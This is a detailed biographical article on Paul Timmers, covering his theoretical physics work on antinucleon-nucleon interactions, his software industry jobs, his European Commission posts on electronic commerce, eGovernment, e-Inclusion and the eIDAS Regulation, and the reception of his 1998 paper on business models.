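# Paul Timmers: a career in physics, the European Commission and academia

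## Career in outline, and the early years in physics and industry (to 1991)

Paul Timmers is a Dutch policy expert and academic who writes on digital technology, cybersecurity and European sovereignty. He trained as a theoretical physicist and worked in office software before joining the European Commission, the European Union's executive body, in 1991. He spent about 25 years there and rose to director. Since 2017 he has held university and advisory posts, including a professorship at KU Leuven, according to TU Wien's *Paul Timmers*.

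The dates below are those that Timmers gives in his *Curriculum Vitae*, which runs to the end of 2018.

| Years | Post | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–1984 | Assistant professor of theoretical physics | University of Nijmegen |
| 1981–1985 | Co-founder and chief executive | Preon, Nijmegen |
| 1984–1991 | Business development manager, office automation software | Philips Data Systems |
| 1991–1994 | Project officer | European Commission |
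| 1994–1996 | Assistant to a director | European Commission |
| 1996–2001 | Deputy head of unit and head of sector, electronic commerce | European Commission |
| 2001–2003 | Member of the cabinet of Commissioner Erkki Liikanen | European Commission |
| 2003–2006 | Head of unit, eGovernment | European Commission |
| 2006–2010 | Head of unit, e-Inclusion | European Commission |
| 2010–2016 | Director, digital society, trust and cybersecurity | European Commission |
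| From 2017 | University, think-tank and advisory posts | Various |

Other biographies give slightly different dates for the directorship. RUSI's *Professor Dr Paul Timmers* gives 2011 as the start, and the e-Governance Conference's *Paul Timmers* (2023) gives 2017 as the end.

### The Commission's structure

Several of these job titles only make sense inside the Commission's hierarchy. At the top, 27 Commissioners, known together as the College, take the political decisions. A new College takes office every five years. The Commission has more than 33,000 staff, and most policy work happens in departments called Directorates-General, or DGs, which prepare and manage policy, law and funding in their own areas. The website EU Employment compares them to national ministries. A director-general heads each DG, which is divided into directorates. These are divided into units, which may contain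 sectors. Timmers spent most of his Commission years in DG INFSO, the department for the information society, and in DG CONNECT, which replaced it in 2012.

A head of unit is a middle manager. In a 2004 decision, the European Commission defined a middle management post as one that appears in the official organisation chart and whose holder permanently manages an administrative unit. Since the European Commission's *Commission Decision amending Decision on appraisal* (2016), a head of unit's appraisal must also assess their performance as a manager. A director is a senior manager, one level up, and is responsible for several units. Timmers's directorate had about 180 people in 2014, as he told Alt and Zimmermann (2014) in *Status of business model and electronic market research*, and its work ranged from drafting law to funding research.

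The cabinet is a small political office outside this hierarchy that advises one Commissioner. It has a chief of staff, a deputy and a handful of members. According to WITA's *Deep Dive Into the Commission Organisation* (2023), some members follow the Commissioner's own field and others follow the work of the rest of the College. The Commissioner gives policy directions to the director-general and receives proposals back. In 2001, Timmers moved from a DG, which writes proposals, to a cabinet, which judges them politically.

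### Physics at Nijmegen

Timmers took his master's degree in physics, cum laude, at the University of Nijmegen (now Radboud University) in 1980 and stayed on as an assistant professor until 1984. He received his doctorate from the department of theoretical high energy physics with the thesis *Nucleon-Antinucleon Interaction*. European University Cyprus' *Paul Timmers* dates it to 1985, as does Timmers himself. Of two papers by his Nijmegen colleagues, *The Antibaryon-Baryon Interactions* (de Swart and Timmermans, 1994) gives 1984 and *The Nijmegen Potentials* (de Swart, Klomp and colleagues, 1995) gives 1985.

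Protons and neutrons, the particles that make up atomic nuclei, are called nucleons. Each has an antiparticle. To study the force between a nucleon and an antinucleon, experimenters fire a beam of antiprotons at protons and record what comes out. Sometimes the antiproton bounces off, and sometimes the pair turns into a neutron and an antineutron, a process called charge exchange. Very often the two annihilate, and their energy goes into mesons, short-lived particles such as the pion. A scattering datum is one measured number from such an experiment, with its error bar, such as how often antiprotons of a given energy leave at a given angle or how often they annihilate. Theorists propose a force, solve the Schrödinger equation for it, and compare the calculated numbers with the measured ones.

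Part of the force comes almost free. Physicists picture the force between two protons as an exchange of mesons, and the rule for swapping a particle with its antiparticle fixes how each contribution changes. de Swart, Rijken and Timmermans (1994), in *p̄p partial-wave analysis and NN potentials*, write the force between two protons, and then between an antiproton and a proton, as

$$V(pp) = V_\pi + V_\rho + V_\omega + V_\varepsilon + \dots$$

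$$V(\bar p p) = V_\pi - V_\rho - V_\omega + V_\varepsilon + \dots$$

The subscripts indicate the exchanged mesons. Between two protons, the repulsion from the ρ and ω largely cancels the attraction from the ε, leaving a fairly weak central force. Between an antiproton and a proton, the ρ and ω terms change sign, so all three terms are attractive and the central force is very strong.

Annihilation, which two protons at these energies do not undergo, is the hard part to model. An antiproton and a proton at rest have enough energy to make 13 neutral pions. On average they make five, and around a hundred different two-meson outcomes contribute significantly, according to *Antiproton-proton partial-wave analysis below 925 MeV/c* (Timmermans, Rijken and de Swart, 1994). Nobody could calculate all of these outcomes, so earlier models simplified the problem. Boundary-condition models, from 1967,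 specified how the quantum wave behaves at some small radius. Optical potentials, from 1968, added an imaginary term to the force, which makes the wave fade as the particles approach. Both approaches absorb the particles without describing what they turn into, and most versions had only two or three adjustable numbers. When the Nijmegen group fitted such an optical model to 3,309 data points, the mismatch was so large that de Swart and colleagues told readers it was not a printing error.

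Timmers, W.A. van der Sanden and J.J. de Swart gave the particles somewhere to go. In *Antinucleon-nucleon potential* (1984), an eight-page article in *Physical Review D*, they coupled each nucleon-antinucleon channel to "effective" annihilation channels. A channel here is one possible set of particles, and an effective channel is a stand-in: a pair of invented mesons that represents a large number of real outcomes. There were two such pairs, one needing little energy to produce and one needing more. The force then becomes a matrix, which Timmers, Timmermans and colleagues (1987), in *Coupled Channels and P-matrix Approach to Baryon-Antibaryon Interactions*, write in this general form:

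$$V = \begin{pmatrix} V_{N\bar N} & V_a \\ \tilde V_a & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top left entry is the force between nucleon and antinucleon. The entries $V_a$ turn that pair into mesons and back, and they weaken as the particles move apart. The zero means that the mesons exert no force on each other, which is a simplification. Solving the equations for all the channels together gives both the scattered wave and the wave that passes into the meson channels. Eliminating the meson channels from the equations recovers an absorbing force of the older kind, except that it depends on the energy and on the wave at more than one point in space.

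The 1984 model also treated the electric attraction and the small mass difference between proton and neutron exactly. The mass difference matters at low energy because charge exchange cannot happen until the antiproton has enough momentum to produce the slightly heavier neutron-antineutron pair. For the nuclear force, the group used an older Nijmegen potential, model D, although a newer one was available. De Swart and colleagues later explained that they already wanted to study reactions that produce strange particles, and only model D had been tested on those.

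The model fitted 977 data points, at beam energies up to 482 MeV (about half the energy contained in a proton's mass), with a chi-squared per data point of 1.39. Chi-squared is a measure of misfit. For each point one takes the gap between the measured and the calculated value, divides it by the measurement error, squares the result, and adds up the squares:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \left( \frac{\text{measured}_i - \text{calculated}_i}{\text{error}_i} \right)^2$$

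If the model is right and the experimenters have judged their errors correctly, each point should contribute about 1 to the total. A value of 1.39 means the typical miss was about 1.2 error bars instead of one. This small excess adds up over 977 points. The total is about 1,360, whereas a perfect model with the roughly 15 adjustable parameters used here should give about 960, give or take 44. By strict statistics, something was still missing from either the model or the quoted errors.

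It was still a good result by the standards of the time. The main rival, an optical potential from a group in Paris, had reached 2.8 in 1982, and de Swart and Timmermans note that the well-known potentials for ordinary proton-proton scattering stood at about 2. But most of the data then available were on the angles at which antiprotons bounce off, with almost nothing on charge exchange or the effects of spin, so the model had passed a fairly narrow test. Most of these comparisons also come from Nijmegen physicists, above all de Swart, who were assessing their own group's work.

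Timmers's thesis applied the method to a harder reaction, in which an antiproton and a proton turn into a Lambda particle (a heavier relative of the proton that contains a strange quark) and its antiparticle. The calculation required as many as 18 coupled channels, according to *Strangeness exchange in antiproton-proton scattering* (Timmermans, Rijken and de Swart, 1992). The model described the old bubble-chamber data well, but a detailed fit proved surprisingly difficult because one component of the force was so strong at short range. De Swart and colleagues count the thesis and an independent study by Tabakin and Eisenstein as the first two theoretical treatments of the reaction.

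Better measurements soon came from LEAR, a low-energy antiproton ring that opened at the CERN laboratory in 1983. In 1987 Timmers was first author of the conference paper already mentioned, which tested the coupled-channels model on 52 new data points for the Lambda reaction. Three versions of the model fitted poorly, with a chi-squared of between 1.77 and 2.46 per degree of freedom (the number of data points less the number of adjustable parameters). A much cruder boundary-condition model, with one more parameter, gave 1.06 and was the only one that could fit the cross-sections and the polarisations together. The paper lists Timmers at the Nijmegen institute, although by his own dates he had been at Philips for about three years. Since it used new LEAR data, it went beyond his thesis work.

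The group then updated the 1984 model and surpassed it with a partial-wave analysis. Rob Timmermans made the update in his own 1991 thesis. It kept the two pairs of invented mesons and, with 26 parameters, reached 1.58 per point on a much larger and more varied set of 3,646 data. The Paris potential, refitted the same year, scored 6.7 on 2,714 data, though the Paris group had kept contradictory measurements that Nijmegen threw out. A partial-wave analysis breaks the scattered wave into components of definite angular momentum and fits each one. Timmermans and colleagues calculated the well-understood forces outside a radius of 1.3 femtometres (a femtometre is a millionth of a billionth of a metre) and replaced everything inside it with a fitted boundary condition. This gave 1.043 on the same 3,646 data. In effect they had given up explaining annihilation in order to describe the scattering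 accurately, which the group had once thought impossible for antiprotons.

That line of work continued long after Timmers left physics. In *Energy-dependent partial-wave analysis of all antiproton-proton scattering data below 925 MeV/c*, Zhou and Timmermans (2012) fitted 3,749 data points, using 46 parameters for the inner region, with a chi-squared of 1.048 per degree of freedom. In their introduction, they list the Nijmegen coupled-channels model among the more sophisticated attempts of the LEAR period, alongside the Paris potential and a model from Pittsburgh. Timmers later credited his habit of thinking in models to his physics background and his business degree.

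### Preon and Philips

Timmers co-founded a company before he finished his doctorate. He lists himself as co-founder and chief executive, from 1981 to 1985, of Preon, a Nijmegen firm that made software and hardware for office automation. This was the usual term for using computers for work such as typing and filing. He gives no figures for Preon's staff, sales or customers, and does not say how it ended.

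From 1984 to 1991 he worked in the Netherlands for Philips Data Systems, the computer business of the Dutch electronics company. His title was business development manager for office automation software, and he also ran a development department and worked on systems architecture. Policy Review TV's *Dr Paul Timmers* instead describes him as a manager in product marketing and head of software development at an unnamed large IT company, and the Oxford Internet Institute's *Paul Timmers* describes him as manager of a software department. He may well have held these roles one after another over the seven years. He also took a computer science degree in 1987 through the company's education programme.

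At Philips, Timmers also worked on international standardisation in X/Open, the industry group for open systems based on Unix. Its members wanted common specifications so that a program written for one manufacturer's computer would also run on another's. Timmers gives this work one line in his CV and doesn't say which specifications he worked on. It is his earliest recorded work on technical standards, a subject that came up again in his Commission posts.

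The order of the two jobs is uncertain. According to the dates on his CV, Preon came first and overlapped with Philips by about a year. In the 2014 interview, Timmers told Alt and Zimmermann that he had run his own IT company before joining the Commission, and that "before that" he had worked for a while at Philips as an IT department manager. The CV is probably more reliable because it gives dates, whereas he made the remark in passing in an answer about his MBA thesis, and by "before that" he may have just meant "also". The CV dates do imply a busy 1984, with a university post, his own company, a new job at Philips and an unfinished doctorate.

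## Electronic commerce policy and the paper on business models, 1991-2001

For his first five years at the Commission, Timmers managed research and innovation projects and then assisted a director. He moved to electronic commerce in 1996. He lists two departments for the decade to 2001, DG ENTR (enterprise) and DG INFSO, but names no project from the first five years. He includes a 1998 "EC concours" among his awards. The EU recruits its permanent officials through competitive examinations of this kind, so he may have been on a temporary contract until then.

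The electronic commerce job is much better documented. In an interview from around 2000 with the Dutch IT magazine Computable, Timmers explained that he and his staff prepared the Commission's electronic commerce policy and started projects. He said they sometimes did little more than bring companies and other parties together, but more often used their analysis to suggest a direction Europe could take. A March 1999 catalogue described more than 350 electronic commerce projects supported by the EU's 1994–1998 research programme, according to *Ecommerce accelerates in Europe* from CORDIS, the Commission's research news and information service. Timmers was also secretary to the G8 Global Marketplace for SMEs, an international effort to get small and medium-sized firms trading online.

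### The 1997 policy

Companies had been trading electronically for over 20 years by then. Retailers and car makers, for example, exchanged orders with partners they already knew, over private networks and in a fixed format known as electronic data interchange (EDI). The Internet opened this trade to strangers and consumers, on a public network with no built-in security. Bar and Murase (1997), in *The Potential for Transatlantic Cooperation in Telecommunications Service Trade in Asia*, cite an estimate of only $350 million for Internet trade in 1996.

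The European Commission responded with *A European initiative in electronic commerce* (1997), a 32-page communication, which is a policy statement without legal force. Martin Bangemann, the Commissioner for industry, and Mario Monti, the Commissioner for the internal market, put it forward jointly in April. Small firms were a particular worry, and European Voice (1997) reported that only 4% of them had Internet access.

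The Commission defined electronic commerce broadly, as any business that firms did electronically with customers, each other or public administrations, including share trading, joint engineering design and after-sales service. It set four aims for 2000, which CORDIS's *European initiative on electronic commerce* summarises. The Commission wanted widespread, affordable access to the necessary networks and products, and favourable rules for the single market, especially on tax and intellectual property. It also wanted firms and workers to gain skills and become more aware of what was possible, and global rules to be compatible with the EU's own.

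The Commission promised to keep regulation light, saying that any new law "should impose the fewest possible burdens on the market". Bar and Murase compared the Commission's text with the American and Japanese policy papers that followed within three months. All three governments professed faith in markets and minimal regulation, but Bar and Murase thought they disagreed about what government should do and what it should leave to business. The Media Leader reported that Monti had already publicly opposed a "bit tax" on data transmission.

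The Commission followed up the communication by proposing two directives on electronic money, according to CORDIS's *Commission proposes rules on electronic money*. It also proposed a general directive on electronic commerce, as foreseen in the 1997 text. The European Parliament backed the Commission's thinking in a May 1998 resolution.

It is unclear how much of the communication Timmers wrote. He told Alt and Zimmermann that he "got involved in writing down the first policy on electronic commerce" with several colleagues. He did not name the document, but the 1997 communication fits the description. It carries the Commission's name rather than those of its drafters. Timmers was well placed to contribute, as he then worked in Directorate-General III, the industry department, which ran the ESPRIT information technology research programme. In *Electronic Commerce in Europe*, Till names it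 as one of three departments with electronic commerce activities, which had agreed to cooperate in January 1997.

### The 1998 article

Timmers said that officials who write policy and decide which research to fund need to know what they are talking about. He was receiving opinions, examples and project proposals from all over Europe, and many of them mentioned business models, a term nobody had really defined. He noticed patterns when he sorted the material, and decided to try to define and classify business models.

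Timmers was also finishing an MBA at Warwick Business School, which he received with distinction in 1998. He said the article sat "nicely in the middle" between the degree and the policy work, and he linked it to his master's thesis. The article drew heavily on marketing theory. Timmers thought that Philip Kotler, who wrote standard marketing textbooks, had often described business models without calling them that. He called the article's timing a lucky strike.

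*Business Models for Electronic Markets* (Timmers, 1998) is a six-page paper in the journal *Electronic Markets*. Computable dates it to July 1998, but CommerceNet, an industry association that reprinted it for its members, gives April.

Timmers defines a business model in three parts:

1. an "architecture for the product, service and information flows", which includes the businesses and people involved and their roles;
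2. the potential benefits for each of them;
3. the sources of revenue.

The first part of the definition describes a whole trade involving several parties, whereas most people would think of a business model as a single company's plan for making money. Timmers also kept strategy out of the definition. He opened the article by asking which business models were emerging and which marketing strategies companies were using, but answered only the first question.

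To find possible models, Timmers broke down the value chain, which is the series of steps by which a company adds value to what it sells, from purchasing to after-sales service. He then asked who deals with whom at each step (one seller with one buyer, one with many, or many with many) and how information from different steps could be recombined. Very many combinations are possible in theory, but he found eleven types in use or in European research projects. The examples below come mostly from Computable.

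| Type | What it does |
|---|---|
| E-shop | Promotes a company on the Web, or sells its goods there |
| E-procurement | Buys or invites tenders online, often for office supplies and the like, as at KLM and Philips |
| E-auction | Runs the bidding online, sometimes with contracts, payment and delivery as well (Infomar) |
| E-mall | Collects e-shops under a shared name (Industry.net) |
| Third-party marketplace | Puts many suppliers' catalogues behind one interface, and often handles orders and payment (Citius, TradeZone) |
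| Virtual community | Lets members supply each other with information (Amazon's readers) |
| Value-chain service provider | Specialises in one function, such as logistics or payment (FedEx, UPS) |
| Value-chain integrator | Joins up the information from several steps in the chain (Marshall Industries) |
| Collaboration platform | Gives companies a place online to work together, for example on a design (GEN/ICS) |
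| Information brokerage | Sells information drawn from the mass of data online, such as customer profiles (Yahoo) |
| Trust services | Certify or notarise documents and transactions as a neutral third party |

Later summaries of these tend to have one fewer entry. Computable merges the last two, and the table of typologies in Alt's *Electronic Markets on business model development* (2020) leaves out trust services.

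Timmers placed the eleven business models on a chart with two axes. One is the degree of innovation, from an electronic copy of an existing way of trading to something that could not be done before. The other is the degree of functional integration, from a single function, such as promotion, to many functions tied together by shared information. The basic e-shop is at the low end of both axes, and the value-chain integrator is at the high end because it depends entirely on moving information between companies. Neither axis has a unit, so the positions are his judgement. The two scores also tend to rise together, which makes the chart look more like a single scale than two independent dimensions.

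### Infomar and Industry.net

Timmers told Computable that Infomar fascinated him most of all the businesses he studied. Infomar was an online auction system for fish that linked buyers, sellers and fishing boats. It connected fish auctions in eight European countries and Taiwan so that they worked as one large market.

This case illustrates the definition. The flow of fish is still from boat to port to buyer, but the information now flows ahead of it, because a crew can offer its catch over the Internet while still at sea and buyers at distant auctions can bid. The actors are the crews, the buyers, the auction houses and the company that runs the system. Timmers lists several benefits of online auctions in general, such as saving time and not having to transport goods until there is a deal. Delaying transport matters a good deal with fish, since a crew that has already sold its catch knows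 where to land it. He gives three sources of revenue for whoever runs such an auction: selling the technology, transaction fees and advertising.

Timmers found it radical that crews could also sell fish they had not yet caught. This is in effect a forward sale, in which the parties agree on a price now for delivery later, and somebody has to bear the risk that the boat comes back empty. He observed that the Dutch expression for cash on delivery, "butter with the fish", no longer applied. Infomar's founders were therefore planning to offer financial services too. A change in the flow of information had thus led to a new service and a possible new source of income, the kind of connection his definition helps to show. He gave no figures for how much fish was sold this way.

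Industry.net was one of the first electronic malls for trade between businesses. Visitors could only look through suppliers' catalogues. In Timmers's terms, only information flowed through it, and ordering, payment and delivery happened elsewhere. When he spoke to Computable, it had gone bankrupt and was trying to start again in another form.

Two cases are too few to show that more integrated models do better, and many highly integrated ventures failed in the same years. Industry.net also met the definition, since it had actors, benefits and presumably some plan for revenue. The definition helps to describe why a business failed, but is much less useful beforehand.

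### The 1999 book

Timmers expanded the article into a 268-page book, *Electronic Commerce* (Timmers, 1999), which Wiley published in October 1999. He wrote it for business managers and concentrated on trade between companies because he thought writers paid too much attention to online shopping. The book starts with the features of Internet commerce and the business models, then covers company cases, competition, marketing strategy and a "roadmap". Computable called it a bestseller and said Korean, Japanese and Chinese translations were on the way.

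It centres on eight cases: Marshall Industries, FedEx, Industry.net, Amazon.com, CitiusNet, TradeZone, GEN/ICS and Infomar. Timmers based them on published material and interviews with managers. By the labels of the magazine Computable, the eight companies cover only seven of the eleven models, with none for e-procurement, information brokerage or trust services. The e-shop is also missing, but that gap hardly matters because Amazon was obviously a shop as well as a community. The cases therefore work better as illustrations of the models than as the practical test Computable described.

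He was surprised to find that Internet technology gave companies no lasting advantage, because competitors soon had it too. Business models were also hard to protect, because anyone could see them and many were very simple, although Priceline had patented its "reverse auction" in the United States in 1998. It did help to have a known brand, market share, good contracts and, above all, trust and well-chosen partners. He thought much of the old economics still applied, including transaction cost theory, which explains when a company should make something itself and when it should buy it.

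Timmers also predicted that electronic marketplaces would be the most important and influential of the models, and by the time of the interview he felt that events were proving him right. In 2014 he corrected this, saying that marketplaces had done very well but that established companies had often built their own, without the independent third party in his 1998 scheme.

### Reception, and his own criticism

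Scholars took up the definition quickly, partly because there were few others. In a 2001 preface for *Electronic Markets*, Alt and Zimmermann reviewed 15 papers from a conference session on business models the year before. Seven never used the term. Only two defined it, and both definitions were based directly or indirectly on Timmers's. His article was by then the most downloaded in the journal's history.

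Other researchers started from Timmers's work. *A Multi-Criteria Taxonomy of Business Models* re-sorts types such as the e-shop and the e-mall by whether a supplier, a customer or a go-between runs them. In *Modeling e-Business with eBML*, Ben Lagha, Osterwalder and Pigneur cite Timmers among those who had classified business models, but complain that few authors defined the term precisely. Their own definition keeps his word "architecture" and adds the customer relationship and costs. Adding costs fills a real gap in his definition, since a list of revenue sources can't show whether a business makes a profit.

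The article is the most cited in the journal's 30 years, according to Alt, the journal's editor. He counted 2,200 citations on Google Scholar in October 2014 and about 4,300 in August 2020, the latest dated count available. So nearly half the citations came in the last six of the 22 years from publication to 2020, long after the dot-com boom that prompted the article. On his CV, Timmers claims about 4,800 citations for the article and the book together.

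By 2014 Timmers thought the article had left out important parts of the setting in which businesses operate, namely regulation and the way people's behaviour and culture change along with business. This is an odd omission for someone who was drafting policy at the time, and Alt and Zimmermann had already included legal issues among their six elements of a business model in 2001. His example was electricity. The companies that run local grids are regulated, and they would have to rethink their business models because of smart meters. But the same meters might reveal which film a household is watching, so the analysis had to include both the regulator and the public. He later researched how regulation affects innovation.

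Timmers also had doubts about classification. It was good for teaching, and the Commission used it to work out which policy should apply to which kind of business, but he thought any scheme captures only a few dimensions and researchers should not "get stuck" in it. He did not think research on business models could predict much either, and gave the example of social networks, which the theory had not predicted. His own list had come fairly close, since it included virtual communities whose members provide the content. As Computable describes them, though, these communities were often a marketing tool for collecting customers' reactions and keeping them loyal.

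## From commissioner's adviser to Commission director, 2001-2017

### Liikanen's cabinet

In 2001 Timmers became a political adviser to Erkki Liikanen, the Commissioner for enterprise and the information society. Timmers's CV lists the telecommunications directives and information society policy as his core subjects. He also followed other Commissioners' work on social and employment policy, his "liaison portfolio".

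The EU was rewriting its telecommunications law at the time. The Commission had proposed the new directives in 2000, before Timmers joined the cabinet, but he was there for much of the negotiation that followed. The European Parliament and the Council, in which national governments vote, adopted the main directives in March 2002. The old rules dated from the break-up of the state telephone monopolies, and the new ones covered all electronic networks, whether telephone, cable or mobile. National regulators now had to study each market, and could impose special duties, such as opening a network to rivals, only on companies with significant market power. Timmers's CV lists the subjects he advised on, but not what he advised.

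### eGovernment

Timmers returned to DG INFSO in 2003 as head of the eGovernment unit. In September of that year the Commission published a communication, *The Role of eGovernment for Europe's Future* (European Commission, 2003). This is presumably the "first European e-Government strategy" that, according to the e-Governance Conference, he led the work on in 2003. "First" seems fair, since *EU eGovernment Policy* (Timmers, 2004), a history of the field that he wrote for a congress in Bratislava, starts in 1993 and includes no earlier Commission strategy devoted to eGovernment. But he had been in the unit for nine months at most when the communication came out, and as in 1997 it carries only the Commission's name.

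The Commission defined eGovernment as the use of information technology in public administrations "combined with organisational change and new skills" to improve services, democratic processes and policies. The organisational change and skills mattered because many governments were simply putting their existing forms online, and the Commission conceded that technology "cannot transform bad procedures into good ones". Average online availability of 20 basic services had risen from 45% to 60% in the year to October 2002, but there was little data on whether people used or benefited from them.

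The communication's case was mostly economic. Administrative obligations cost an estimated 2–3% of GDP and weighed most heavily on small firms. Setting up a company took from a few days to more than a month and cost up to 1,500 euros. The Commission wanted governments to offer services through digital television, mobile phones and public access points as well as computers, to buy goods electronically, and to open their services to people from other member states. This required interoperability, the ability of computer systems and the offices using them to exchange information and work together. The Commission thought it was the right time to cooperate on electronic identity because most countries had barely started on it. Because the communication had no legal force, much of it appealed to governments for political leadership.

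A year later in Bratislava, Timmers reported mixed progress. Availability had reached 67% in 2003, and the share of services that people could complete entirely online had risen from 20% to 45% in two years. About 80% of users were satisfied, but only 30–40% had noticed a real improvement in service, which he linked to the need to reorganise the offices behind the websites. He also saw little progress on inclusion. He cites no survey for these figures, but they do not seem chosen to flatter his own policy.

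He also presented recommendations that the heads of the national eGovernment programmes had agreed in Amsterdam the month before. They wanted to measure the effects of services instead of whether they were online, and suggested targets such as cutting the administrative burden by 25% and having identification that worked across borders by 2010.

Some of this reappears in the European Commission's *i2010 eGovernment Action Plan* (2006), which came out in April 2006, the year Timmers changed units. It had five objectives for 2010:

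- all citizens, including disadvantaged groups, should benefit from online services;
- administrations should become more efficient, and users more satisfied;
- all public procurement should be possible electronically, and at least half should actually happen that way;
- people and firms should be able to identify themselves securely to public services anywhere in the EU;
- governments should have shown that digital tools for public debate and democratic participation work.

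Only the procurement objective included percentages. The Commission also reported that electronic invoicing in Denmark saved taxpayers 150 million euros a year and businesses 50 million, and that the whole EU could save over 50 billion. Scaling up the Danish total by population gives only about 17 billion, so the larger figure must depend on other assumptions.

The identification objective had the most lasting consequences. The Commission wanted countries to keep their own identification systems and recognise each other's, rather than adopt a European identity card. It planned a roadmap for 2006, common specifications for 2007, large pilots for 2008 and a review for 2010. It also said it would consider whether electronic identification needed legislation, and listed patient records and electronic prescriptions among the services that might work across borders. Timmers would return to both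 subjects as a director.

### e-Inclusion and Chapel Hill

From 2006 to 2010 Timmers headed the unit for e-Inclusion, which Policy Review TV calls "ICT (information and communication technologies) for Inclusion". The post dealt with the weakness he had pointed out in Bratislava. The unit's main initiative was the *European i2010 initiative on e-Inclusion*, a Commission communication of November 2007. It aimed to close gaps in broadband coverage, accessibility and digital skills, help groups at risk of exclusion take part, and coordinate existing European and national work. It also announced an awareness campaign for 2008. Ministers meeting in Riga in 2006 had promised to halve the gap in Internet use for groups at risk by 2010.

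On his CV, Timmers describes both headships in general terms: policy development, research management, international cooperation, staff and budgets. He does not mention the 2007 communication, so it is reasonable to connect him with the initiative through his post, but not to credit him with its contents. He does list a 2017 award from AAATE, a European association for assistive technology, for outstanding work in that field. He was also guest editor of an issue on inclusive ICT business for *Electronic Markets*, which had published his 1998 article.

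Timmers was a European Union research fellow in political science and sociology at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, a fellowship he dates to 2008–2009. He studied the sociology of ageing, which was close to his work on e-Inclusion, and ran a research project on the relationship between legislation and innovation.

Timmers later told Alt and Zimmermann that he had studied business models in one area of health care and how legislation would influence them. He concluded mainly that there was no good account of how a particular rule pushes companies towards a particular business model. He thought there was "much speculation" about regulation holding back innovation. He said it might also encourage innovation, because a new rule makes people aware of a problem, and much innovation starts with that awareness. He gave no cases or numbers in the interview, so this remains a hypothesis,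 but it does explain an interest that went beyond health. As a director he was soon helping to write rules that he expected to create markets, for instance in cyber insurance.

### The directorate

Sources give different dates for when Timmers became a director: 2010 on his CV, 2011 in the RUSI biography and 2012 in Alt and Zimmermann. Part of the disagreement comes from a change in the directorate itself. The formal appointment was in 2011. MLex's *Commission appoints a new Deputy Director General and a new Director* (2011) carries an official statement naming him director for "ICT addressing societal challenges", along with Maarten Verwey's appointment to the economics department. MLex dates it 5 April, but Agence Europe's *Appointments* (2011) reported Verwey's appointment on 5 May, so MLex may have swapped the day and month of 4 May. Timmers may have been acting director before then,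 which would explain the 2010 date, though he doesn't say so.

The 2012 date matches a reorganisation in which DG INFSO became DG CONNECT on 1 July (*A new Directorate General*, 2012). The Commission wanted the department to be less fragmented, with fewer managers and closer links between policy and research, according to *The Commission changes* by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A draft organisation chart from April (DG CONNECT, 2012) already listed Timmers as head of Directorate H, "Sustainable & Secure Society". So 2012 is when he took over the directorate under its new name, not when he became a director.

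The directorate's name changed several times. An undated conference biography from the DG INFSO years gives it as both "ICT addressing Societal Challenges" and "ICT for Societal Applications". It became "Sustainable & Secure Society" in 2012, was "Digital Society, Trust & Security" by May 2016, and ended up as "Digital Society, Trust and Cybersecurity", the name Timmers uses on his CV for the whole period. The later names included security, which had started as one item in a directorate about health, ageing and cities.

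DG CONNECT's *Who we are and what we do* describes the 2012 structure, in which the directorate had five policy units and one unit for administration and finance.

| Unit | Task |
|---|---|
| Health and well-being | Digital health policy, research and legislation |
| Digital social platforms | Technology that helps people to age well |
| Public services | eGovernment across borders, including five large pilot projects |
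| Trust and security | Security of networks, and privacy online |
| Smart cities and sustainability | Technology for energy saving, transport and cities |

Inclusion moved to another directorate. This matches Timmers's CV, which shows his responsibility for it ending in 2012. But some of the work stayed with him, since his unit for ageing still had to finish a proposed directive on accessible websites that year.

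Much of the work had little to do with legislation. For example, the European Innovation Partnership on healthy ageing brought together care providers, companies, researchers, public authorities and investors. Its political target was to add two healthy years to Europeans' lives by 2020. Timmers told Alt and Zimmermann that showing that innovation really improved health was particularly challenging, and that his staff had asked academics for a model connecting individual projects to the target. In energy, his staff worked with the Americans on common terms for smart grids. He also negotiated with China and Japan, and sat for a time on the board that checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments.

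His CV gives the directorate a staff of 150, fewer than the 180 he mentioned in 2014. Both could be right, since the CV covers the whole directorship and may give an average or a later figure. On the same CV, Timmers lists three budgets:

- 2.5 billion euros for research and innovation in Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014–2020;
- 700 million euros for deployment under the Connecting Europe Facility, which paid for digital services that public bodies actually ran;
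- 60 million euros for the operations of ENISA, on whose board he sat.

He gives no period for these sums, but they must be totals for several years, because ENISA cost only about 10 million euros a year at the time. The 2.5 billion was only about 3% of Horizon 2020, which was worth nearly 80 billion. He did not decide alone how to spend it, because committees of member states had a say in the research programmes. He co-chaired the committee work for three large parts of Horizon 2020: health, security and social sciences.

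### The eIDAS Regulation

Timmers explains his work best with a story about a Belgian who falls ill in Austria. The patient shows a Belgian electronic identity card and the Austrian doctor logs in with an Austrian one. Together they open the patient's record, and the doctor issues an electronic prescription.

In this story, Austria accepts the Belgian card under the eIDAS Regulation. A member state may notify its national identification system to the Commission, which publishes it after the other countries have had a chance to examine it. Each system has a low, substantial or high level of assurance, depending on how reliably it confirms that people are who they claim to be. If an online public service requires a substantial or high level, it must also accept any published foreign system whose level is at least as high. An Austrian service passes the request through a national gateway to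 its Belgian counterpart, the patient logs in as at home, and Belgium sends back a confirmed name, date of birth and identifier, so the countries don't have to merge their databases.

The second half of the regulation covers electronic signatures and other "trust services", such as electronic seals and time stamps. A qualified electronic signature, the most secure kind, has the same legal effect as a handwritten one throughout the EU. Timmers gave the example of a company that bids for a public contract in another country and signs with a certificate from its provider at home.

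But eIDAS covers only part of what the patient needs. It doesn't give the Austrian doctor a right to see the record or make Belgian records readable in Austria. Timmers told Alt and Zimmermann that this also required countries to agree on how to exchange patient data and on common terms for things like medicines. A separate directive dealt with health care across borders. The Commission was paying for tests of the technology while the law was being passed. The story therefore illustrates well what Timmers wanted to achieve, but slightly overstates what eIDAS does.

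The Commission proposed the regulation in June 2012, and Parliament approved it in April 2014. In May, Timmers described it as a law that "we recently managed to get adopted", two months before the Council's formal vote. Most of the rules on trust services applied from July 2016. The duty to recognise foreign identification only began in September 2018, after he had left the Commission.

His own part in eIDAS is hard to establish. On his CV he lists it among the laws that came out of his policy work, and includes negotiations with Parliament and the Council. But in its April 2012 chart, less than two months before the proposal came out, DG CONNECT placed the eIDAS legislation team under another official, Andrea Servida, as a task force outside the six units of Directorate H. So Timmers probably did not run the drafting team, although his unit for public services worked on the cross-border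 pilots and he spoke for the law two years later as part of his portfolio. The idea goes back at least to the 2006 action plan, when he was in eGovernment.

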